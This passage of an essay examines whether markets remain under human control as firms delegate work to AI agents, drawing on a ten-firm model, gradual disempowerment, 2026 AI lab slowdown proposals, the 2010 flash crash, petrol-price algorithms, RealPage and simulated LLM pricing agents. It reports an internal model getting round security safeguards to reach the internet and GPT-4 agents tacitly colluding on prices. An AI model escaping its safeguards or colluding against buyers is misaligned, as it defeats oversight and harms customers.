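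Even an excellent warning would leave the second part of the condition unmet. A manager who has read it can see that the other nine firms might legitimately resent the 4.5 that her delegation costs them, but it doesn't follow that they can legitimately blame her for the whole loss. If we read the condition loosely enough that ten well-informed managers satisfy it, an economy could satisfy it even though nobody could prevent the result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted tracing to guarantee that somebody along the chain could and would prevent it.

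A warning matters more when it reaches someone who already has the authority to act. If a regulator with the power to limit delegation receives a clear forecast and leaves it unread, she can no longer plead ignorance. She meets both parts of the condition because she had the role and was in a position to understand.

### When a few developers supply everyone

If all ten firms instead rent their agents from one developer, somebody connected with the agents' design can now see all ten delegations and could stop them with a single decision. If AI spreads through the economy from a few large suppliers, tracing may become easier as delegation grows.

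The case for this is strongest when the harm comes from a fault in the shared model. If the same hiring software turned down the same applicants at every employer in a region, the developer might notice the pattern by comparing results across its customers, which no single employer could do. The developer would also have a duty to look, as a pilot has a duty to check an aircraft's systems before relying on them. A single supplier makes such harm more likely, because every firm gets the same fault, but it also makes it easier to identify who should have found the fault.

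The ten firms' loss is different because their agents have no fault. Still, a developer that supplied all of them would bear considerable responsibility. Suppose it charges each firm 1 for its agent. When c is 0.5, all ten still delegate and each ends up with −3, so the developer earns 10 while the firms lose 30 in total. If the people who run the developer know this and carry on, they resemble the commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon. We then know whom to blame, which is a large part of the purpose of tracing.

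It is less clear that the developer also has the right role. It can limit delegation, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* holds that responsibility should match both the ability and the authority to control an outcome. Nobody has authorised a software company to decide how many firms in a town may replace their drivers, and many people would object if it tried. It seems unfair to blame the developer for not making a decision it can't legitimately make. The town could give it the authority, but then a private company would be setting policy for everyone. Or the town could require the developer to report what it sees to a regulator, giving her the knowledge she lacks.

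The argument also depends on how firms get their AI. If each ran its own copy of a model that anyone can download, the developer could not see what they were doing or stop them. If two developers supplied five firms each, either could halve the loss by withdrawing, unless its customers moved to the other.

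## Competition and the power to do otherwise

According to one argument, delegation cannot have taken the economy out of human control, because managers who hand work to AI agents can say that they chose every step. The argument has four premises.

1. Each firm chose freely to delegate.
2. Each firm could have refused, and could still take the work back.
3. A firm that chose freely and can stop is in control of its own delegation.
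4. The total consists only of the firms' separate delegations.
5. Therefore, people are in control of the total.

A firm that delegates work to AI can usually take it back at first, but this may become harder with time. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that once people expect AI to take over a task, firms and workers have less reason to invest in the skills people need to do it. A haulage firm that hands its rotas to an AI agent may, five years later, have nobody left who knows how to write them.

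In the ten-firm example, a firm takes the work back once c, the cost that each delegation imposes on every firm, passes 3. If rebuilding a human team also cost a firm the equivalent of £2 million a year, the firm would keep its agent until c passed 5, by which point all ten would be losing 47 each. Every firm could still stop, but the harm would have to become much worse before any of them did.

Even if stopping is easy, the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose ten people in separate rooms each type one letter, and a machine joins the letters into a string. Each person chose freely and could have typed a different letter, and the string consists only of their letters, yet nobody controlled what the string would be. The fourth premise is true, but it concerns what the total is made of, and a person can control a part without controlling how the parts combine.

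### Each firm and all firms

A defender of the argument might reply that the ten people controlled the string together, since together they could have typed anything. Whether this is right depends on what "could" means.

Even if each firm could refuse AI on its own, it doesn't follow that all of them could refuse together, and the reverse doesn't follow either. Suppose only enough customers will pay extra for human drivers to keep one haulage firm in business. Any one firm could then afford to refuse AI as long as the others didn't, but they couldn't all afford to. The ten firms are in the opposite position, because a firm that refuses alone may not be able to afford it, but none of them loses anything if all ten refuse.

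It also matters whether all of them could refuse on purpose. The ten people in separate rooms might type "lighthouse" by chance, since each of them can type the right letter. But they couldn't do it on purpose, because none of them knows what the others are typing or which letter is theirs. If they could talk for a minute beforehand, they would succeed on the first try. Talking would give the group a new ability without making anyone better at typing.

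### The rival who would do it anyway

Managers who accept that the total is worrying may still say that their decision makes no difference, because if they don't delegate, a competitor will. Suppose the haulage firm considers keeping all its driving jobs, but a rival is ready to bid for its contracts using an AI agent and fewer drivers. The town would then lose six jobs whatever the firm did.

The rival looks rather like the device in Jones's brain, since each waits while somebody else decides and would secure the same result anyway.

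But the device would make Jones himself choose Gore, whereas the rival does not interfere with the firm's decision. If the manager refuses to delegate, her firm will not delegate, but because of the rival the town will end up with the same number of jobs. Jones has guidance control of his vote but no regulative control over it. The manager has both kinds of control over what her firm does, and lacks regulative control only over how many jobs the town has.

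This makes the manager's excuse weaker than the one Jones could offer. If Jones is responsible for his vote even though he couldn't have chosen otherwise, she can hardly escape responsibility for delegating just because somebody else would have done it.

The loss of the six jobs is a separate matter because it is a consequence of the manager's act. Under Fischer's rule for consequences, we ignore unused backups, such as a rival that never bid for the contracts. Without that rival, the jobs would survive if the manager kept them. She therefore has guidance control of their loss, although she could not have prevented it.

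If the rival won the contracts last month, we can't ignore that, and the manager resembles Joan, who could not keep the missile away from Washington. Most competitors fall between these cases. They have already delegated some work and cut some prices, and may or may not try to win this firm's customers. The 1997 version of Fischer's rule also assumes that only one causal sequence leads to the outcome. That assumption fits a market where one firm has acted and the others are waiting better than one where they are all acting at once.

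Another difference helps the manager. Jones knows nothing about the device, but the manager knows about her rival and may be acting because of it. Removing the device would not change what Jones did or why. Likewise, any of the ten firms would still delegate for the same reason if its rivals vanished. But if the manager would have kept her drivers had nobody threatened her contracts, the rival is part of what caused her decision. She still weighed her options and chose, but unlike Jones, she can complain of pressure.

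People may disagree about such managers because they value different things in responsibility. Fischer distinguishes two views of what we value when we hold people responsible. On one, we value a person's making a certain kind of difference to the world. On the other, which he prefers, we value a kind of self-expression. If making a difference is what matters, a manager whom a rival would immediately replace bears little responsibility, since the town ends up the same. If self-expression is what matters, her act still counts toward her responsibility.

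Fischer may be right about when to blame someone, but a town that wants to keep its driving jobs needs a different number of jobs to be possible. On Fischer's view, every manager could be fully responsible for her own decision even though no one could change the number of jobs.

### Who controls what

The argument from voluntariness relies on each firm's control over its own act. Guidance and regulative control both look different when we consider the total delegation by all firms.

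| | Guidance control | Regulative control |
|---|---|---|
| One firm's own delegation | Yes, because the firm's own deliberation produces it | Yes, though refusing may be expensive |
| The total, as seen by one firm | Only of the firm's own contribution | Very little, and none if a rival would take its place |
| The total, as seen by all the firms together | No, because nobody's deliberation about the total produced it | In a sense, since there would be no loss if all refused, but they have no way to decide this |

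When c is 0.5, one firm's refusal to delegate reduces the ten firms' total loss only from 20 to 18, and the loss returns to 20 if a newcomer that delegates replaces that firm.

The learner driver steered but had no alternative. The firms are in the reverse position, because together they could have taken the town's economy in a different direction, but none of them was steering it.

Two cases by the philosopher Alison McIntyre, which Fischer discusses, help answer whether a power that nobody can use is a power at all. In one, a forest ranger is too lazy to light a backfire that she believes would stop a forest fire. Unknown to her, her fuel tank has leaked and her matches are wet, so she would have failed if she had tried. In the other, the tank is full and the matches are dry, but a neurologist hired by opponents of fire prevention is monitoring her brain and would have stopped her from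 choosing to act if she had seriously considered it. She doesn't, so he does nothing.

The ranger could not have stopped the fire in either case, but McIntyre holds her responsible for its spread only when the matches are dry, because then she would have succeeded if she had decided to act and tried. Fischer reaches the same conclusion by looking at how her failure to act actually came about.

A single firm that wants to save the town is like the ranger with wet matches, because the town would suffer most of the loss even if the firm decided to refuse and did so. All ten firms together are more like the ranger with dry matches. If they decided to refuse, nothing external would stop them, so the obstacle is in reaching that decision. But the ranger decided for her own reasons to leave the fire alone, whereas the ten firms never decided anything together, so we can't trace the loss to any collective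 deliberation.

The ten firms therefore seem to have an opportunity to do otherwise but lack the means to take it. If a drought hit the town, by contrast, they would have no opportunity, because no agreement among them could make it rain.

The means could be as simple as a contract in which each firm promises not to delegate, and which takes effect only when all ten have signed. When c is 0.5, a manager risks nothing by signing. If another firm refuses, she is still free to delegate, and if all ten sign, each firm ends up with 0 instead of −2. A court would have to enforce the contract, since each firm would still gain by breaking it. The contract would also not bind newcomers, and competition authorities tend to be suspicious of rivals who agree to hold back. But if those problems could be solved, the ten firms would gain real control over the total without any change in what each wants.

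### Whether the threat of ruin is coercion

Kulveit and colleagues expect that those who resist the pressure to replace people with AI will eventually lose their place to those who don't. If refusing would ruin a firm, the firm may not seem to have chosen freely. Fischer lists coercion alongside hypnosis and brainwashing as something that can rule out moral responsibility.

Someone who coerces you usually threatens you to make you do something, as a robber does to get your wallet. A competitor would prefer that the haulage firm keep all its drivers, because it could then undercut the firm's prices. The firm is under real pressure to delegate, but nobody is applying that pressure to make it delegate, so "coercion" is the wrong word.

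Circumstances can put people under enough pressure to excuse what they do, even when nobody is coercing them. Aristotle discussed a captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm. The captain chooses to do it, but no sensible person would blame him. A manager may be in a similar position if six people will lose their jobs when she delegates to AI, but forty will lose them when her firm fails because she did not. This excuse requires that the danger be real and fairly near. A firm that could survive for years on thinner profits is not yet in such danger, and the excuse does not seem to cover a manager who delegates simply because it is more profitable.

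In the ten-firm example, the managers also cause the storm themselves. Suppose a firm fails if it loses more than 4 in a year. When c is 0.5 and the other nine firms have delegated, a firm that refuses loses 4.5 and fails, while one that delegates loses 2 and survives. The danger each manager cites as an excuse therefore comes from the other nine firms' delegation, and her own delegation adds to the danger that their managers cite.

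This is awkward for anyone who argues from voluntariness. If the threat of ruin excuses the managers, then they did not choose freely in the sense the argument needs. If it doesn't, each manager is responsible for her own delegation, but still no one controls the total amount of delegation.

### What AI developers did in 2026

Companies that build AI have to decide how fast to improve their models while competitors do the same. Part of that decision is how much of their own research to hand over to AI. This makes their choice a closer parallel than it may seem to that of an ordinary firm, such as a box maker deciding whether to let an agent set its prices, although the businesses are different.

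In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A manager reasons in much the same way when she sees no point in keeping her drivers while a rival is waiting to take her contracts.

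By September, Anthropic's chief executive was calling for everybody to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) linked to a July letter called "Pacing the Frontier" and proposed three steps, which differ in who has to act. One step is for a company to let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. A company can do this without anybody else's agreement, and Anthropic immediately committed to it. Another step, setting common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, requires companies in democratic countries to act together. Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments.

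Several of his competitors agreed with him. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, endorsed the call but thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, adds Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to the supporters. Alberto also reports that President Trump refused, and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

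The day before the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Altman had told his staff OpenAI was open to slowing down but that he worried competitors would not want to coordinate. Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat* mentions this report beside Amodei's proposal. So the heads of four rival companies supported a slower pace in some form, and the measure two of them adopted straight away was the one each could take alone. They could talk, unlike the people typing letters, but this did not give them a way to act together.

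The companies may not all have wanted the same thing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it down, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A slowdown that preserves the leader's position may appeal more to the leader than to its competitors.

Later that month OpenAI, acting on its own, delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining (the long first stage of training) its next model until at least January. He stressed that no security incident had prompted the delay. Lotz notes that both companies have acknowledged the competitive disadvantage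 of slowing down.

These delays count against the claim that competitors cannot hold back. Both companies were competing intensely, and neither waited for the other to stop first. A manager who says that competition left her no choice about her drivers has to explain why two AI developers were able to choose delay.

There are reasons not to make too much of these delays, however. The announced delays are short so far, and they are consistent with Kulveit and colleagues' prediction, which is only that those who resist will *eventually* be displaced. Both companies also kept releasing frontier models. According to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 the same month it announced its delay.

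OpenAI also had reasons of its own to stop, since a model that escapes its safeguards can badly damage the company that made it. Like one of the ten firms once c passes 3, it could have stopped out of self-interest alone. Anthropic's delay is better evidence because nothing had gone wrong, although Anthropic also benefits from a safer model.

The two companies may also have had more room to hold back than a box maker would. Alberto thinks they dominate the frontier and that others will find it hard to catch up. If he is right, few rivals could have taken their place. Karpf reports that Anthropic had made a profit for two quarters in a row. But he also thinks it was beating OpenAI, so the leader was not the only company to pause.

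The most useful evidence may be the difference between what Anthropic does alone and what it wants the law to require of everyone. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would include a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes this as a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, roughly a sixth to a quarter as long.

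Competition is probably not the whole explanation. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic calls its waiting period experimental, and Amodei said that it could grow. But the difference is what we would expect if a firm that holds back alone bears the full disadvantage of doing so. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, responded to the essay that blog posts are nice but laws are better.

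Rivals, unlike the device in Jones's brain, may also copy a firm's restraint instead of taking advantage of it. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. OpenAI's decision to match the commitment on evaluators fits this account.

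In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi objects that a company racing to stay ahead so that others will follow its example also makes them race faster. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that being ahead accelerates the field. He considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, yet Zvi adds that the evaluators have not received the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. If competition makes companies reluctant to let anyone check their promises, it also makes each company less able to rely on the others' promises.

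Zvi also asks Amodei whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone relevant. Amodei writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. This is a reason against pausing while others continue. His other reasons, that AI has great benefits and that he thinks companies can build it safely, would apply even to a joint pause, so he might well say no. In that case, he would not see a joint pause as something he wants but cannot get because of competition.

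But he also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. If Anthropic kept that promise while other companies disagreed, it would show that Anthropic controlled its own decisions, but the other companies could carry on.

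## Markets where many firms already delegated to algorithms

Firms in several markets handed decisions to software years before anyone sold AI agents, and regulators and economists have examined some of these markets closely. They did not ask about tracking or tracing, so judging the markets by those conditions goes beyond their findings. In the market where the share-price crash of 6 May 2010 began, traders could not talk to each other about slowing down, as the heads of rival AI companies can, because the exchange does not reveal whose orders they are trading against.

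### The crash of May 2010

At 2:32 that afternoon, a group of mutual funds began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis rise and fall with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so selling them would protect the funds if the shares they owned fell. The funds left the selling to a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale took.

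Staff at the CFTC and SEC, the federal agencies that regulate futures and share trading, reconstructed what followed in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes their account at length. At first, other traders, including high-frequency traders, bought what the program sold. High-frequency traders' computers buy and sell within seconds and never hold much for long. But buyers became scarce. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in thirteen minutes, and by 2:45:28 buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's system then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied, and by 3:08 the E-mini had nearly returned to its level before the crash.

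The funds' program followed its rule but probably served the funds badly. Trading volume is usually a fair sign of how many people want to buy, but it was a poor one that afternoon. *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press article from FOW, quotes the staff report on a fourteen-second stretch in which high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, and ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with. They were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth. The whole market must have traded about 55,000 contracts, and under the program's 9% rule this churning counted as room to sell nearly 5,000 more. Like the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow, the program relied on a signal that normally accompanies what its owners cared about.

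The high-frequency traders' own programs look better. Kirilenko and colleagues used confidential records that identified the account behind every trade to sort more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. Sixteen counted as high-frequency traders, and they did about a third of all trading in the three days before the crash. The second-by-second relationship between these accounts' holdings and the price was the same during the crash as on the earlier days. Together the sixteen never held more than about 4,000 contracts. With the slower market makers included, the total stayed below 6,000, about as many as the funds were selling every two minutes. A trading firm has good reason to limit how much it can lose, and these programs kept within such limits.

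The programs behaved much the same that day as on ordinary days, but the market as a whole did not track any reason that we could easily name. Prices were nearly back where they started within 36 minutes, so it is hard to believe that the fall reflected a change in what the companies were worth. Small investors were also caught in the fall. Many had left stop-loss orders, which instruct a broker to sell a share if its price drops to a certain level. People leave these orders to avoid a large loss, but that afternoon the orders could cause one, because more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

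The most natural people to hold accountable are those at the mutual funds who chose the rule. They could not have predicted what the high-frequency traders would do, but they could have foreseen that they might push the price down hard. In Fischer and Tognazzini's terms, they could have foreseen the outcome under a broad description. They were about to make the largest change in any trader's daily position that year, in an unusually nervous market, with no minimum price.

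Accounts differ on how aggressively the program sold. The market-data firm Nanex argued that it never sent orders that would execute immediately, which would mean that it waited for buyers. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, Menkveld and Yueshen studied the same sale and found that half of its orders were market orders, which sell at once at the best available price. Even if Nanex is wrong, the funds did not choose the other traders' programs. The regulators' staff had far better data than any trader and still took nearly five months to publish their findings, so it is doubtful that anyone understood the whole event while it was happening.

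The funds could have set a minimum price, which might have prevented the crash. One high-frequency trader could have switched off its program, but with fifteen others still trading this would probably have changed little. The exchange had more control over total trading than any one trader did. Its system paused trading automatically at 2:45:28 because people had decided beforehand that it should do so when a chain of stop orders threatened to move the price too far. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders time to enter and change orders. The company has an interest in saying so, but the timing in the staff report is consistent with its account. The people who set the limit resemble the commander who decides in advance where, and for how long, the shell may search.

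### One adopter or two

The crash was obvious to everyone watching, but economists needed statistics to detect what changed at German petrol stations after the stations adopted pricing software.

Software that learns how to set petrol prices became widely available in Germany in 2017. It takes in a station's costs and sales and its rivals' prices, tries a price, and adjusts it according to the results. The companies that sell it say most customers let it run without human intervention. Germany requires stations to report their prices to a public database, so each station's software can track every rival's prices.

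Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied how pricing software affected gas stations' margins, the difference between the price of fuel and its cost to the station. They could not see which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from abrupt changes in pricing, a method that Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, explain in an article of the same name. The team tracked four aspects of a station's pricing: how often it changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to the price of crude oil and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, just as the software arrived.

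Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because stations that were about to do well anyway might have been keener to buy the software. The team therefore used how widely a station's brand had adopted it as a sign of encouragement from headquarters. If that encouragement affected a station's margin only by making adoption more likely, any resulting difference in margins must come from the software. The team estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%. Pump prices rose by a smaller percentage, because the margin is only part of the price.

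Margins did not rise at stations without local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted. An earlier working paper by Assad found that in markets with two stations, margins did not change when one adopted and rose by 28% when both did. The size of the effect varies between accounts, but in all of them margins rise substantially only when every station adopts. Clark and Ershov give almost 40% for markets of two or three stations in which all adopt, while the announcement of a talk by Ershov, hosted by the marketing institute MSI (2024), gives 30%.

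This could have happened without any agreement between the stations. In markets where all stations had adopted pricing algorithms, a station became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut with its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A cut that a rival matches immediately wins few customers, so neither station has much reason to cut prices.

Each station's software seems to have tracked its owner's wish for profit quite well. The joint result tracked the owners' shared interest better than before, and the drivers' interest worse. In a market with two stations, either owner could have prevented this alone by not delegating her pricing, which no single firm among the ten in the invented town could do. Each owner therefore had the power to do otherwise over the joint result as well as her own prices, but she had no financial reason to use it because the drivers bore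 the cost.

So the people who could prevent a bad result of delegation are sometimes the ones who gain from it.

Tracing works less well here. An owner could see that her margin had improved, but she would have had to guess whether her rival used similar software and whether that was the cause. Clark and Ershov did not know whether competing stations had bought their software from the same seller. They add that adopting such software independently would not break competition law in most countries, because the authorities look for communication between firms. They also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the software firms or petrol brands. If their estimates are right, drivers had good reason to complain but no particular person or firm to complain to.

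Since 1 April 2026, Germany has allowed petrol stations to raise their prices only once a day, at noon, though it did not make this change because of the software. According to the German competition authority's *Weitergabe der Energiesteuersenkung* (2026), stations now change prices just under eight times a day on average, whereas the authority had previously seen up to fifty changes a day in some cases. According to AFP's *Kartellamt* (2026), the broadcaster SWR found that about one in four stations had broken the rule at least once by the end of April.

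It is unclear whether drivers gained. DICE's *12 O'Clock Fuel Rule* (2026) reports that economists at two German institutes compared about 15,000 stations over two-week periods before and after the change and found that margins on petrol had risen by about six cents a litre. Andreas Mundt, the head of the competition authority, objected that they had not looked at how much fuel people bought at each price, and that many drivers may have filled up when it was cheap. The period was also short, and conflict in Iran was disturbing fuel prices at the time. By September, according to ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026), the lower prices people had hoped for had not arrived, and the upper house of parliament was considering whether to abolish the rule.

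The noon rule suggests that a government can quickly change how often and when thousands of stations raise their prices without getting the price level it wanted. The rule is not a test of pricing software, because it applies to every station.

### Landlords with the same supplier

If the allegations against them are true, American landlords who used software from the company RealPage were connected much more closely than the German stations, whose programs had only outside information about one another.

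RealPage sells software that helps landlords set rents. Tenants, the Justice Department and several states accused the company and its customers of breaking competition law by using landlords' confidential data to push up rents. Lawyers call this kind of arrangement hub-and-spoke collusion, because the competitors coordinate through a shared supplier instead of directly. WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reports that North Carolina's attorney general alleged landlords used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom flats in and around Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham.

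The largest cases have ended in settlements, so no court has tested these claims at trial. In May 2026 a federal judge approved a settlement between RealPage and the Justice Department (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage admitted no wrongdoing but must stop using confidential information to help landlords set rents. North Carolina is pursuing its own case.

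In October a judge in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements worth about $360 million between renters and dozens of corporate landlords (Monterose, 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). The settlements cover people who rented homes priced with RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025. According to the official settlement website (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*), the court had not decided who was right, and the settling defendants denied all the allegations. A legal expert quoted in Strupp (2026), *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, called the outcome "not the final word necessarily".

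Settlements don't establish whether the software raised rents, or by how much. If the allegations are true, each landlord's software served that landlord's wish for income, and rents across a city tracked the landlords' joint interest at the tenants' expense, much as margins did at the petrol stations.

The big difference is that RealPage could have stopped it by changing every landlord's software at once, as its settlement with the Justice Department now requires. Landlords could also have stopped using the software. Greystar, one of the largest landlords in the country, agreed not to use RealPage to set rents as part of a $7 million settlement with several states.

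Because the firms shared a supplier, there was also a company to take legal action against. Drivers in a German town may have suffered the kind of harm the renters allege, but prosecutors had no known exchange of private data to investigate. Legal responsibility seems to depend as much on how the firms' programs were connected as on how they affected customers.

The tracing condition is partly about blame, so it is not fully met even when there is a supplier to sue. The landlords have agreed to pay renters and RealPage has agreed to change its product, but they all deny doing anything wrong, and nobody has accepted responsibility for the rents.

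The settlement with the Justice Department may also leave part of the problem in place. It restricts the data that RealPage may use, but the German software seems to have weakened competition using prices that anyone could look up. Rental software could perhaps do the same with advertised rents, though it might be harder because tenants are usually bound by a lease, while drivers can change stations whenever they need fuel. A landlord who cuts rents therefore wins tenants slowly, which gives rivals less reason to respond at once but also makes the cut less attractive. We can't tell from the petrol results which effect would be stronger.

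### Language models that set prices and shop

In the simulations that Clark and Ershov review, simpler learning programs can gradually discover how to keep prices high by punishing any rival that cuts its prices. Other combinations of programs make markets more competitive, and in 2023 Clark and Ershov saw no consensus on which result to expect.

Language models start with extensive knowledge of business, so they may need less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 agents in charge of competing firms in a simulated market. They instructed each agent to pursue its own firm's long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents could see past prices but could not talk to each other, and they quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. Seemingly harmless phrases in the instructions affected how far above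 that level prices rose. The researchers also found that the agents' concern about price wars, expressed in their written plans, helped keep prices high.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the experiment is better evidence of what can happen than of what current models would do. The result is still a problem for tracing. A petrol station owner who buys pricing software at least knows she is making a decision about prices, but a shopkeeper who picks one harmless-looking phrase over another may be changing what customers pay at every shop in town, with no obvious way to find out.

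Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market where some AI agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. When the search tools worked perfectly, the best models came close to the best possible result for customers, but results got much worse as the market grew. All the models had a strong tendency to accept the first offer they received, so businesses gained ten to thirty times as much from replying quickly as from making a better offer.

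This is a failure of tracking within a single system, since a customer who wants a good dinner doesn't care which restaurant answered first. It could easily spread, because if most diners used such agents, restaurants would have good reason to spend money on faster replies instead of better food. Fixing the agents would solve this problem, but in the pricing experiment, an agent that is better at making money for its firm might leave buyers worse off.

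Unlike real markets, neither simulation included managers who might notice something odd and switch their agents off, or customers who could complain. The German stations' customers, however, seem to have noticed little.

### The cases compared

The table applies the conditions to each case. The RealPage row assumes that the allegations are true, and the judgments in every row are open to dispute.

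| Case | Does one party's software track its owner's reasons? | Does anyone answer for that software? | Whose reasons does the joint result track? | Does anyone answer for the joint result? | Who could have changed the joint result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash of May 2010 | The funds' program poorly, the fast traders' programs fairly well | Yes, each firm | Nobody's, for about half an hour | The funds, in part | The exchange, and perhaps the funds |
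| Petrol stations that all adopted | Yes | Yes, the owner | The owners' | Nobody clearly | Either owner, where there were two |
| Landlords using RealPage | Yes | The landlord and RealPage | The landlords' | RealPage and the landlords, though they deny wrongdoing | RealPage, and to some extent large landlords |
| GPT-4 agents setting prices (simulated) | Yes, as far as profit goes | Doubtful, since small changes in wording matter | The sellers' | Nobody clearly | Whoever writes the instructions, perhaps without knowing it |
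| Agents shopping for customers (simulated) | No, they favour the first offer | The developer, in part | Those of the quickest sellers | The developer, in part | The developer |

In the pricing cases, the joint result tracks the sellers' reasons quite well. The ten firms' case is somewhat different, because the firms that delegated also lost. The closest real example of that is the crash, in which the funds were selling into a fall that their own program had helped to cause.

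None of these markets shows what would happen if firms throughout an economy delegated most of their decisions. The software mainly set prices or placed orders, and it did not decide whom to hire or what to make. Most of the people it harmed earned their living elsewhere. German drivers who paid more for petrol, for example, still had their wages. So these cases don't test the model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, which depends on lost wages.

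In the real markets where researchers could measure an effect, they also had a baseline for comparison. Kirilenko and colleagues had the three days before the crash, and Assad and colleagues had the 80% of stations that didn't appear to have adopted algorithmic pricing. If nearly every firm in every industry delegated at about the same time, economists would have few firms that hadn't delegated to use as a baseline, and might struggle to separate the effects of delegation from everything else that changed.

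We also cannot use these cases to estimate how often delegation goes wrong. We know about the crash because prices collapsed in public, and about RealPage because people sued. The petrol study was possible because Germany collects petrol prices. Markets where software made prices fairer or supplies steadier would be much less likely to come before a court or regulator, so the recorded cases probably overrepresent failures. But software may also have quietly raised prices, as it seems to have done in Germany, in markets where nobody keeps the records that would reveal it.

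## What is lost if markets were never closely controlled

Nothing in the ten-firm example depends on AI. In 1950, each firm could have moved some of its work to a cheaper country instead. If the gains and costs were the same, the total would be the same, and the managers, the regulator and the economist would be no more able to answer for it.

If markets were never closely controlled, that is a problem for anyone who uses tracking and tracing to criticise economy-wide delegation. Factory owners filled towns with smoke long before they had computers, and in a recession millions of people lose their jobs without anyone deciding that they should. Prices make markets respond to what people want, but they leave out harms without a price and the wants of people without money. If economies run by people also fail the test, then failing it can't be what is wrong with delegating to AI. People also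 can't lose control they never had, an argument that *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) credits to Lee (2021).

Kulveit and colleagues claim that two kinds of influence have kept the economy, culture and states roughly in line with what people want, and that AI could weaken both. They don't claim that people used to control markets closely. They grant that these systems have never fully satisfied people, point out that human trafficking is still a widespread industry, and cite Leggett's argument that corporations can be legally obliged to harm people where regulation is weak.

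### Explicit and implicit influence

People influence the economy explicitly when they vote, strike, boycott a company, give to a cause or refuse to work in an industry they dislike. They also influence it implicitly, because it can't run without them. In a rich country you can reliably buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas, most of whom have never thought about you, are paid enough to supply it. You have the money to pay them mainly because other people pay for your work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and for over a century about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour.

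Governments similarly need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given them reasons to build schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and they may refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which get their income from sources such as oil and can be less attentive to their citizens. Cultural customs have also needed human followers to spread, so a custom that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them.

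If AI does the work, explicit influence weakens first. Employers can replace strikers, industries that people refuse to join can use AI instead, and consumers with lower incomes have less money to withhold. Implicit influence then weakens because output, tax revenue and policing no longer require many people. Kulveit and colleagues stress that even the worst past economies and regimes relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. An economy that didn't need people could fail to meet those needs without collapsing as a result.

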